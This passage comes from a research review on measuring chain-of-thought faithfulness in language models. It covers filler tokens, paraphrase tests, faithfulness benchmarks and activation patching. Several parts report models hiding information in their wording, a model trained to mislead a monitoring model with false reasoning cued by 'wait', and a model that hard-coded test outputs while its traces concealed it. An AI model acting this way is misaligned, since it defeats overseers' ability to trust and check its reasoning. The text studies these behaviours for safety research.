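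The model learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions that listed the pairwise sums, which it could compute all at once. Solutions in which each step depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots. Theory suggests a similar limit, that dots let a model do more work in parallel but, unlike written intermediate results, don't let it carry out arbitrarily long sequences of dependent steps.

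Newer models benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, and it got 45.2% right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised this to 51.0%. Nonsense Latin text and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. The oldest model to show a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the 2023 result became outdated soon after it was published.

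Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The filler was again counting, this time from 1 to 100. These are some of their results:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Arithmetic, filler (%) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Multiplication, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
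| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The benefit of filler depends on both the model and the task. High accuracy without filler can also hide it. GPT-5.5 got at least 98.5% right on both tasks without filler, which left almost no room for improvement.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model worked on the problem while processing the filler. In a multiplication experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading any earlier text, including the question. The gain remained, so it must have had another cause, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention.

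The best evidence for hidden work comes from reading and altering the model's internal states. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They used the logit lens, which translates an internal state into the tokens it most strongly favours. On questions of this kind, the first number (here 74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model answered correctly, but when it answered wrongly, the two numbers usually appeared without the sum.

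The researchers also copied the internal states at the dots from one question into another. Both questions required adding the same number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, but the facts differed. After the transplant, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The model was therefore using information stored at the dots, although most transplants didn't fully replace its answer. On systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

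A changed answer after truncation is therefore harder to interpret than it was in 2023. Researchers could replace the deleted text with filler of the same length to measure how much of the effect comes from losing room to compute. On Greenblatt's problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 90.6% right when it could reason in writing, about 45 points more than when it couldn't. Filler text that consisted of counting provided only about six of those points, so most of the benefit presumably came from the written steps.

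That comparison may miss hidden work that a model does while writing ordinary sentences, but the evidence for such work is weaker. In the experiment with two word problems, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded the model in several ways for moving its work on the second problem into the trace for the first. The model never did so, and always found an easier way to increase its reward. Brauer and colleagues also looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it wrote out solutions to systems of equations. Each intermediate value tended to appear internally just before the model wrote it down. This is better evidence than a changed answer would be that the written steps were accurate, although it covers only one simple type of problem.

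### Information hidden in the wording

A model could also use its text as a code. It might write a numbered list when it is favouring one answer and a bulleted list when it is favouring another, then use the list format to choose its final answer. Deleting the trace would change the answer, but a reader would miss the information that mattered. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, or steganography when the text hides a message.

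Paraphrasing can break such a code. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, but rewording a trace while a model is using it can cause other problems. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) reports that asking a Claude model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing might therefore come from the unfamiliar format.

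To avoid this, Roger trained the model on reworded traces. He had another model paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were almost equally accurate on new maths problems. Copies trained to answer with no reasoning, or after counting to 3,000, did much worse. The written steps were clearly useful, and paraphrasing them preserved most of the benefit.

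But a paraphrase removes a code only if the code depends on details that the paraphrase changes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach can't detect codes that survive paraphrasing. If a model signalled its answer by the order in which it discussed the options, a good paraphrase would preserve the signal. Unchanged accuracy could therefore mean either that the trace had no code or that its code survived.

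Baherwani and colleagues observed something similar in a model they rewarded for answering correctly while misleading a second model that read its trace. The first model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then reason falsely towards a wrong answer. It then used that word as a cue to return to its first answer. A paraphrase that replaced "wait" with "hold on" might well leave this trick intact. The model depended on its trace, but anyone who took the text at face value would reach the wrong conclusion.

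Paraphrase tests also usually measure accuracy, so they can't detect a code that serves some purpose other than getting the right answer. They can show that a model's performance on the tested problems doesn't rely much on the details the paraphrase removed.

### What text dependence is enough for

Text dependence shows only that a trace is faithful in a weak sense, meaning that its content helped to produce the answer. This is close to what Barez and colleagues call a causal chain of thought. A changed answer is not enough to establish even this weak faithfulness. Researchers have to rule out that the change came from random variation, the strangeness of the edited text or the loss of tokens for computation, and the answer should change in the way the edit implies.

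A changed answer can support a somewhat stronger claim when the model can't solve the problem without writing. If the model needs to write out a multiplication, and its answer follows every change to the written numbers, the written steps are probably the calculation it used. The trace is then a good account of how the model got from those numbers to its answer, though not necessarily of why it chose that calculation.

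Text dependence, however strong, is not enough for faithfulness in the full sense, which requires a trace to include the decisive causes of the answer. When experimenters replace a trace, they override whatever led the model to write it. Suppose one model reaches an argument for B by considering the evidence, while another writes the same argument because a professor favoured B. If the professor's opinion affects the second model only through what it writes, and both models read the text in the same way, any given cut to the trace will affect both models equally. They will get the same score, although only the second model's trace leaves out the decisive cause of its answer.

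## How do the tests perform when the true reasoning is known?

Tests of a chain of thought need to be checked on cases where the model's true reasoning is already known, just as researchers try a blood test on people known to be sick or healthy before doctors rely on it. Without knowing how the model reasoned, nobody can say which test is right when two disagree, as with the traces that failed Zaman and Srivastava's hint test but passed their filler test. Lanham and colleagues had no cases where the reasoning was known in 2023.

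### Why known cases are hard to build

Researchers had the same problem with an older kind of explanation, which scores each word of an input by how much it influenced a model. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six metrics for judging such explanations. For one film review, the same explanation ranked first of four under one metric and last under another.

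To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. They noted that measuring it requires pairs in which one explanation is more faithful, but nobody can guarantee that while the right way to measure faithfulness is still in dispute. So they used pairs that were very likely to be in the right order. If the chance of a wrong order is below ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They created the less faithful explanation in each pair by giving every word a random score.

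That doesn't work for a chain of thought, because a random string of words isn't an explanation. Experts could label real traces, as they did for *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) considers human evaluation infeasible, because people would have to judge whether a trace matches reasoning they can't see. Simple mistakes can also make labels unreliable. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that the documentation for one human-labelled benchmark swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers.

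Another option is to train a model to have a particular fault. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on prompts that already contained the answer, followed by ordinary worked reasoning. They treat any reasoning the trained model writes as post-hoc by design. That is plausible, but the model could still take its answer from the last line of its trace. They acknowledge that nobody has a ground-truth label for healthy reasoning, so they count the model as healthy before this training.

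### Self-consistency

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that the existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests change what a model reads and check whether its outputs are still consistent with each other, but they don't compare the explanation with the model's internal processes.

In one example of the adding-mistakes test, the question is what 3! equals. The trace works out 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, an experimenter changes the 6 to an 8, and the model still answers 6. Since the question is still in the prompt, the test can't distinguish a model that is faithful to its trace from one that is faithful to the question.

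In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model trained to imitate human answers and explanations could use separate parameters to produce each. Its answers and explanations would agree, but the explanations would give no information about how it got its answers.

This argument works best for explanations that a model writes after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so editing it reveals something about how the model uses the text, though not why the model wrote it. Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that self-consistency is necessary is less convincing, at least for self-consistency as these tests measure it, because a model that corrects the planted 8 fails even if its original trace was accurate.

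Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values instead of hand-made edits to the prompt. Shapley values estimate how much each input token contributes to an output by averaging the effect of adding that token to many different subsets of the others. CC-SHAP calculates these contributions once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compares them. If the word "Paris" mostly drove the answer and "France" mostly drove the explanation, the score would be low. They class CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency too, and say that the search for a true measure of faithfulness remains open.

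### Two models with different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, build pairs of explanations without random text or human labels. They change the facts stored in a model so that they can predict the reasoning behind its answers.

For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", the experimenters edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should now answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy but unfaithful for the second. The experimenters then give the Berlin copy this explanation and the equivalent one for London in turn, as if each were the copy's own reasoning, and calculate a faithfulness score for each. A good metric should give the Berlin explanation the higher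 score.

They call the share of pairs that a metric gets right its causal diagnosticity:

*D*(*F*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*F*(*M*, *e*ᵢ) > *F*(*M*, *e*′ᵢ)].

Here *F* is the metric, *M* is the edited model, *e*ᵢ is the explanation that fits *M* and *e*′ᵢ is the one that fits the other model. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. In the final version of the paper, a tie counts as half, so a metric that doesn't distinguish between the explanations scores 50%.

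This design controls for disguised accuracy quite well. The two explanations have the same question, model and intended answer, so a metric can't score well just by tracking how easy the question is or how capable the model is.

The benchmark has four tasks. Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Paris. In the analogy task, a model completes pairs such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", and it can do so by treating Athens as a capital or just as a city. In object counting, a model might have to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An edit that reclassifies countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture leaves the answer at two. The multi-hop task requires several facts. For example, a question comparing the descendants of Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar has the same answer whether Genghis Khan had seven children or eleven.

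Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics, one of them in two versions, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Besides the four tests from 2023, they included CC-SHAP and simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. The averages in the last column come from the published scores:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen / Gemma (%) | Analogy, Qwen / Gemma (%) | Counting, Qwen / Gemma (%) | Multi-hop, Qwen / Gemma (%) | Average (%) |
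|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 82.8 / 89.3 | 56.1 / 81.0 | 63.0 / 84.3 | 68.2 / 58.5 | 72.9 |
| Early answering | 75.6 / 83.8 | 53.4 / 85.9 | 56.6 / 72.4 | 46.8 / 43.5 | 64.8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 55.4 / 54.0 | 34.5 / 89.8 | 55.1 / 46.6 | 43.8 / 65.8 | 55.6 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 55.9 / 59.8 | 31.8 / 93.9 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 44.2 / 48.8 | 54.9 |
| Adding mistakes | 53.4 / 42.7 | 59.0 / 63.9 | 61.4 / 57.9 | 54.2 / 40.2 | 54.1 |
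| Simulatability | 50.1 / 50.7 | 50.1 / 50.1 | 49.9 / 50.0 | 50.2 / 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 55.6 / 52.5 | 53.5 / 43.0 | 42.5 / 38.5 | 44.8 / 52.5 | 47.9 |

Only the filler tokens test beat 50% by a statistically significant margin in all eight cases. Early answering did well on facts but fell below 50% on multi-hop questions, the task closest to a real chain of thought. Adding mistakes was barely better than chance on average, and paraphrasing was slightly worse.

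Early answering here cuts the explanation once, keeping the first third of its characters. In one published example, this leaves only "Satchel Paige profess", and the model's confidence in "No" drops from 96% to 5%. Yet the prompt still states that Paige plays hurling, which is enough to conclude that he doesn't play baseball. The broken word probably caused much of the drop. When Zaman and Srivastava cut explanations at more natural points, the results for the two models moved closer together on three of the four tasks.

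### Why graded scores did better

The 2023 tests record only whether the answer changed. For their main results, Zaman and Srivastava instead measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed, and they compared the two kinds of score on Qwen. For fact-checking, using the confidence score raised the result for the filler tokens test from 50.0% to 82.8%, for early answering from 49.6% to 75.6%, and for adding mistakes from 49.3% to 53.4%.

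A yes-or-no score does badly because it is usually the same for both explanations. Suppose removing the Berlin explanation lowers the Berlin model's confidence in "No" from 96% to 60%, while removing the London one lowers it from 80% to 60%. The answer is "No" throughout, so the yes-or-no scores tie. The graded scores are 36 points and 20 points, which identifies the right explanation. If 90% of pairs tie, even a metric that gets all the others right can score only 55%.

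Paraphrasing was the exception, with a lower graded score on three of the four tasks. A yes-or-no score that is useless for comparing two traces may still be informative when averaged over thousands, which is how Lanham and colleagues used theirs. The benchmark evaluates scores for single explanations, so it doesn't test the area over the curve.

### What the filler score compares

In the main experiment, the filler test replaced each character of an explanation with three dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with just three dots, which raised the score in all eight cases. Qwen's score on facts, for example, went from 82.8% to 94.8%.

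This result is less impressive than it looks. With a single set of dots, the model reads exactly the same text after the replacement, whichever explanation was there before. Let *p*(*e*) be its confidence in "No" after reading explanation *e*, and *p*(dots) its confidence after reading the dots. If both explanations lead to "No", the difference between their scores is

[*p*(*e*) − *p*(dots)] − [*p*(*e*′) − *p*(dots)] = *p*(*e*) − *p*(*e*′).

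The dots cancel out, so the metric gets the pair right whenever the Berlin model is more confident in "No" after reading about Berlin than after reading about London. The published results fit this, because Qwen scores 94.8% on facts and 78.6% on analogies whether the test uses dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks.

So the best score in the benchmark shows that a model is more confident after reading an explanation that matches its stored knowledge. That can help someone choose between two explanations of the same answer. But a researcher normally has only one trace, so the size of the drop matters, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

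The ranking also depends on whether the score includes the direction of the change. An earlier version of the paper used only the size of the change, and the filler test scored 29.9% on facts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing an explanation that contradicts the model's knowledge probably raises its confidence in the answer. The final version scores that increase as negative, while the earlier one treated it as a large effect, which counted as a sign of faithfulness.

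*CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses filler tokens and early answering as its main tests because the benchmark ranked them among the most reliable. But the paper describes the filler test as checking whether the answer changes, and that yes-or-no version scored between 44% and 50% on the four tasks.

A poor result for adding mistakes doesn't prove that the test measures text dependence badly. If the Berlin model follows any explanation it reads, its answer depends on the London explanation as much as on the Berlin one, and even a perfect measure of text dependence would score 50%. The poor result does suggest that text dependence is a poor guide to which explanation is faithful.

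### Did the edits take hold?

The benchmark works only if the edited model reasons from the new fact. In the main experiment, the edit is a sentence in the prompt that gives the model a new fact and tells it to use that fact, so the "two models" are one network with two prompts. The unfaithful explanation often contradicts a sentence in the prompt, which is easier to detect than a conflict with knowledge stored in the network.

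Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing how well each model predicted the two explanations, assuming it should predict the faithful one better. This was true for nearly all fact-checking pairs, fewer of the multi-hop and counting pairs, and less than half of the analogy pairs. They suspect that the models' existing knowledge of famous capitals interfered with the analogy results.

If an edit fails, the label on a pair may be wrong. For a metric that truly picks the right explanation with probability *d*, and a share *w* of pairs with reversed labels, the measured score is

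*d*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *d*)*w*.

A metric that is right 90% of the time would score only 58% if 40% of the labels were reversed, so the analogy results are hard to interpret. Only the model with altered capitals provides a way to distinguish the two explanations, because Paris is a city in France in both models. The wording of the explanations could also affect the results. The faithful explanation always mentions cities and the unfaithful one capitals, so a metric that favoured one phrasing could score very high or very low. This may be why CC-SHAP scored 31.8% on one model and 93.9% on the other.

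They also repeated the experiment with MEMIT, a method that changes facts in the network's parameters. It improved the edits for analogies and counting but made them much less successful for fact-checking. The choice of method significantly changed the metrics' scores only on fact-checking.

The explanations are artificial. Most are a sentence or two, written to bring out the difference between the models, such as "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball." When Qwen wrote its own explanations, limited to 100 tokens, most metrics scored somewhat lower, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On analogies and counting, Qwen's explanations often didn't reflect the edit at all, so they couldn't serve as known cases. A model may also respond differently to a sentence written by someone else than to its own text, as Macar and colleagues found with inserted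 doubts. Neither kind of explanation resembles the long traces of current reasoning models.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built a later benchmark without editing the models' knowledge. They designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations the model must have made, which let them label 3,066 traces from ten models automatically. Most metrics performed close to chance, and they got worse on longer traces. The best metric for whole traces scored 0.70, meaning it had a 70% chance of ranking a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. A different metric was best for single steps, at 0.59. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that labels of this kind are tied to specially constructed tasks and may not generalise. Still, the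 results from two benchmarks built in very different ways indicate that most of these scores are weak evidence about any single trace.

### Editing the text or the internal state

Researchers can compare a metric with an intervention inside the model instead of judging it by labelled explanations. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) does this with chains of invented facts. Suppose a prompt states that Dax's mentor is Grunkum, Grunkum's rival is Wemby, and Tolvin's rival is Peska, and asks for the rival of Dax's mentor. The model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and "Wemby" as its second.

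In the text-editing test, the experimenters change "Grunkum" to "Tolvin", delete everything after it and let the model continue. The other test uses activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. The experimenters run the model on a prompt where Dax's mentor is Tolvin and save its internal states where it writes that name. In the original run, they then replace the states at "Grunkum" with the saved ones, leaving the written word unchanged. Either test counts as a success only if the model answers "Peska", so a change caused by confusion doesn't count.

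For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, text editing produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time and patching 76.9%. In 111 matched cases only text editing succeeded, and in 14 only patching did. Patching the same states into a random position worked only 11.3% of the time, so the position of the written step mattered. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps, and that its scores should be treated as upper bounds on that dependence.

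But patching may also understate that dependence. As a control, they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the model needs to answer, and this produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Text editing had a higher success rate than this control, so perhaps five of the 11 points come from the limits of patching. One likely limit is that they patched only one layer. Later words can still pick up the name "Grunkum" from the layers below, so the model receives both names. When they patched an earlier layer, closer to the text, the success rate rose slightly to 78.3%.

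The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points with two steps compared with 6.6 points with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane find this worrying because people trust fluent reasoning most on easy problems. A model might well solve a two-step problem internally and rely less on what it wrote. However, they altered every step, including the last, which only names the answer. The last step accounts for half of the alterations on two-step problems but only a sixth on six-step ones. If patching is worse at making a model copy a new name than at making it look something up, the gap would shrink as problems got longer even if reliance on the text stayed the same. Separate results for the last step would show whether this explains the pattern.

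In the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, patching succeeded in only 54.8% of cases at the best middle layer. The success rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two steps to 29.7% on those with six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as a sign that the weaker model's reasoning becomes mere narration on harder problems.

They kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 problems for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. The two models' scores therefore come from different sets of problems, as they do with other filters for correctness.

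A model also has to be accurate to reach the predicted answer. After a change to the first of six steps, it has to make five more lookups without a mistake. Suppose a model always uses its written steps but gets each later lookup right only 80% of the time. If the change is equally likely to be at any step, the model would reach the predicted answer 90% of the time with two steps and 61% with six, even though it relies on the text just as much in both cases.

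The smaller model's text-editing score suggests that something like this happened. That score stayed 9 to 19 points above the patching score, so it must also have fallen by at least 28 points. But mistakes in later lookups should mostly produce other wrong answers, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that at most 19% of patches to a written step did so. If that limit also holds for the smaller model on six-step problems, the model kept its original answer more than half the time, and lack of skill would explain only part of the fall.

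## Do newer measures avoid the same problems?

Three measures from 2026 use a model's probabilities, gradients or internal features rather than only counting changed answers, and none requires anyone to write a mistake into a trace. Each avoids some of the earlier problems, but all three scores can still change with how sure the model is of its answer or how easily it could have answered without reasoning. One measure makes reasoning on easy questions look the most faithful, whereas the 2023 tests made it look the least faithful.

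### Information that bypasses the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt *P* to the chain of thought *C*, and from there to the answer *A*. If a model follows a hint that its trace never mentions, some information has gone straight from the prompt to the answer. They set three requirements:

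- Sufficiency means that the trace determines the answer. The entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace, should be low.
- Completeness means that the trace contains everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. The mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*), which is how much the prompt reveals about the answer beyond what the trace does, should be close to zero.
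- Necessity means that altering the trace changes the answer.

In these terms, truncation tests measure necessity and hint tests check for incompleteness. Sufficiency alone is weak evidence that the model used its trace, because a trace that ends with "so the answer is B" is sufficient either way.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the trace. For the other two properties, they block the model's attention, the mechanism by which it reads earlier text, and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the probabilities of its answers move:

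KL direct effect = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*) ]

KL necessity = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) ].

A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and a high necessity. But KL necessity is a graded version of deleting the trace, so it is also confounded by task accuracy. Suppose a model is 99% sure of its answer with the trace. KL necessity is about 0.02 if the model is still 95% sure without the trace, and about 1.54 if it is only 20% sure. A model that can do the task without a trace will score low, however accurately its trace describes its reasoning.

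The direct effect also has a gap, because the block only keeps the model from accessing the prompt when it answers, and the model has already processed the prompt along with the trace. The internal states at the trace's words could carry a hint forward without the text mentioning it, much as DeepSeek V3 stored numbers at rows of dots. The score would count the hint as information that went through the trace.

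Their other method uses gradients. Let *g*ₜ be how strongly the model's loss on its answer (a measure of how unlikely it finds that answer) reacts to a tiny change in the numbers that represent token *t*. Then

gradient direct effect = (sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt) / (sum over all tokens)

gradient necessity = (sum of *g*ₜ over the trace) / (sum over all tokens).

This avoids strange edits because nobody deletes or rewrites anything. However, the two shares and the answer's share always add up to 1. When the answer is short, one score nearly determines the other, so they are hardly separate evidence of completeness and necessity.

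Trace length is another likely confound, because the formula for gradient necessity doesn't correct for it. If a prompt has 100 tokens, a trace has 300 and all of them matter equally, gradient necessity is 75%, ignoring the answer. If a wordier trace has 900 tokens that each matter just as much, it is 90%. Even tokens that barely matter raise the score slightly, because *g*ₜ can't be negative.

### A check on two models

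Jia and colleagues checked their measures on Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave both models graduate-level science questions and kept those on which a hint changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's traces did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on sufficiency and both gradient measures, but DeepSeek scored as more faithful on KL necessity, by a statistically significant margin.

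With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The statistical tests show that the models differ on each measure, but trace length or confidence could cause those differences. Benchmarks of causal diagnosticity avoid this problem by comparing two explanations for the same model.

The reversed KL result may also be less of a failure than it seems. The hint puts an answer in the prompt, so a model can use that answer without needing its trace, and still honestly say in the trace that it used the hint.

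Jia and colleagues also warn that the KL direct effect becomes unreliable when answers are nearly certain. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and blocking the prompt makes it switch from one to the other. If the model is 90% sure of its answer both times, the divergence is about 1.8. If it is 99.99% sure both times, the divergence is about 9.2, although the switch is the same. In a model trained to repair code, they found that the score depended strongly on the answer's entropy, but the direction of the relationship was inconsistent. The gradient version changed more smoothly, so they made it their main measure.

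Their training experiments are better evidence for the gradient scores, because they compare models with the same starting point. In one, they rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for code that passed a set of visible tests. After ordinary training, the model hard-coded the expected outputs in a lookup table, but its traces almost never revealed this. Three of four altered training methods made the hard-coding appear in the trace much more often, and the same three lowered the gradient direct effect. But some of these methods work by weakening the direct route from prompt to answer, which the score measures, so some improvement was to be expected. A trace that contains the lookup table also makes the final code easy to predict, which improves the sufficiency score almost automatically.

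### Steps that support each other on paper

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare the earlier steps in a trace that a model statistically relies on with the ones that its text presents as support. A language model reads the trace and lists the smallest set of earlier steps needed to derive each step and the answer.

Take an invented question about the price of two £80 shirts at 15% off. Step 1 works out a discount of £12, step 2 a sale price of £68 and step 3 a total of £136. On paper, the answer needs only step 3. Suppose the model gives "136" a probability of 99% after reading all three steps, 90% after reading only step 3, and 30% after reading none. Two divergences describe these changes:

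*D*₁ = *D*_KL[ *p*(answer | all steps) ‖ *p*(answer | supporting steps) ] ≈ 0.07

*D*₂ = *D*_KL[ *p*(answer | supporting steps) ‖ *p*(answer | no steps) ] ≈ 0.79.

The answer's unfaithfulness is *D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂), or about 0.08, where *D*₁ is reliance on steps that the text doesn't present as support and *D*₂ is reliance on steps that the text does present as support. The score for the whole trace uses the same formula, with *D*₁ and *D*₂ each summed over all the steps and the answer. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ were 0 and 5 for step 2, and 1 and 4 for step 3, the trace would score about 0.10. Step 1 adds nothing because no steps come before it.

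Unlike the truncation and corruption tests, this method doesn't treat an unchanged answer as a failure. It also counts a side calculation that doesn't contribute to the answer as inefficient, but not necessarily unfaithful.

Redundancy is still a problem. If a trace finds 15% of 80 in two ways, the annotator has to choose one of them as the answer's smallest support. Any reliance on the other then counts as unfaithful, even though the reader can see both. The method also shows the model traces with steps missing, which are an unusual kind of text. The annotations seem fairly stable. Three language models largely agreed on which steps supported which, and the average score for one model on a maths benchmark stayed between 19% and 21%. The three annotating models could still share the same mistakes.

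### Has uncertainty replaced accuracy?

The score seems largely unrelated to accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random incorrect answer scores higher than a random correct one, minus the chance that it scores lower. For answer unfaithfulness, delta ranged from −0.12 to 0.25 across models and datasets, with no consistent sign.

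Their whole-trace score is a little less independent of accuracy. On the two maths benchmarks, incorrect answers had slightly higher scores in all six combinations of model and benchmark, with deltas from 0.14 to 0.22. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the direction of the difference varied. Each comparison is between answers by one model on one dataset, whereas Bentham and colleagues found their correlation across models and benchmarks, so the new result doesn't rule out a similar pattern at that level.

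Answer unfaithfulness rose with uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues measured as the entropy of the model's predictions while it wrote the answer. The Spearman rank correlation was positive for every model and dataset, ranging from 0.330 to 0.796. For *D*₁ alone, it ranged from 0.483 to 0.883.

Part of this link probably comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose removing the extra steps halves the odds of the model's answer. If the model was 60% sure, *D*₁ is about 0.06. If it was 99.99% sure, *D*₁ is about 0.00003, nearly 2,000 times smaller, although the steps contributed equally strong evidence in both cases. *D*₂ can still be large for the confident answer if the supporting steps took the model from a guess to near certainty, and the final score will then be close to zero.

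This could also explain why the score tracks uncertainty but not correctness. By the end of a trace, a model often assigns a probability near 1 to the answer the trace has just reached, whether or not that answer is correct.

There may also be a real link, since a model that draws on conflicting steps could reasonably be less sure of its answer. The correlation also weakens earlier in the trace. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one maths benchmark, it fell from 0.65 at the answer to 0.23 for steps one link away, and was near zero or slightly negative beyond that. If the arithmetic were the whole explanation, the correlation might be similar throughout, although uncertainty in the middle of a trace may mostly be about wording. A better test would compare answers that the model is equally sure of. Until someone does this, uncertainty is a likely confound for the answer score.

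A model's ability to answer without reasoning can also affect this score. If the probabilities in the shirt example were 99%, 98% and 97%, the steps would barely matter, but the answer's unfaithfulness would rise from 0.08 to about 0.62. This happens because both divergences are tiny, so their ratio can take almost any value.

This affects the hint experiment that Liu and colleagues used to validate the score. They told the model that an expert had endorsed its earlier answer and instructed it not to reveal this. Answer unfaithfulness rose on all three datasets, for example from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder maths benchmark. But *D*₁ and *D*₂ both take the prompt as given, so neither directly measures reliance on the hint. If the scoring prompt included the hint, it already contained the answer, so the written steps would add less and the ratio could rise for the same reason as on an easy question.

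### Features used for reasoning and for answering

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares a model's internal states when it answers directly and when it answers after a trace. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each internal state as a short list of active features from a set of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

The experimenters record the active features at the point where the model is about to answer, once with a trace and once without, and find the features that both lists share. They then subtract the shared features from the internal state in the direct run:

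Δ*p* = *p*(answer) − *p*(answer after removing the shared features).

If the answer's probability drops from 80% to 20%, Δ*p* is 0.60. The paper interprets a high value as a sign of faithfulness, because the concepts active after the trace also support the direct answer.

As a control, the experimenters removed the same number of features, chosen at random from those that were active in the direct run but not shared. If removing any features would disturb the model, this should lower the probability as much as removing the shared ones. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, removing random features lowered the probability by 0.18 on average, and removing shared features lowered it by 0.92. The paper describes the random effects as close to zero, but for Llama 3.1 8B on the same task the drop was 0.20, about half the 0.37 drop from removing shared features. In another control, removing the same number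 of the strongest features had about as much effect as removing the shared ones, so shared features may matter mainly because they tend to be strong.

This method doesn't edit the text, so the wording of an edit can't confuse the model. But it puts the model into an internal state that it might never reach by itself, which is similar to the earlier problem with edited text. Like Tutek and colleagues, the experimenters keep only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace.

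Confidence limits this score directly. A probability of 20% can't fall by more than 20 points, so Δ*p* can never exceed the model's confidence in its direct answer. The table shows the average Δ*p* across each model's layers, next to the early-answering AOC that Lanham and colleagues found for their 2023 model:

| Task | 2023 AOC | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
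| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
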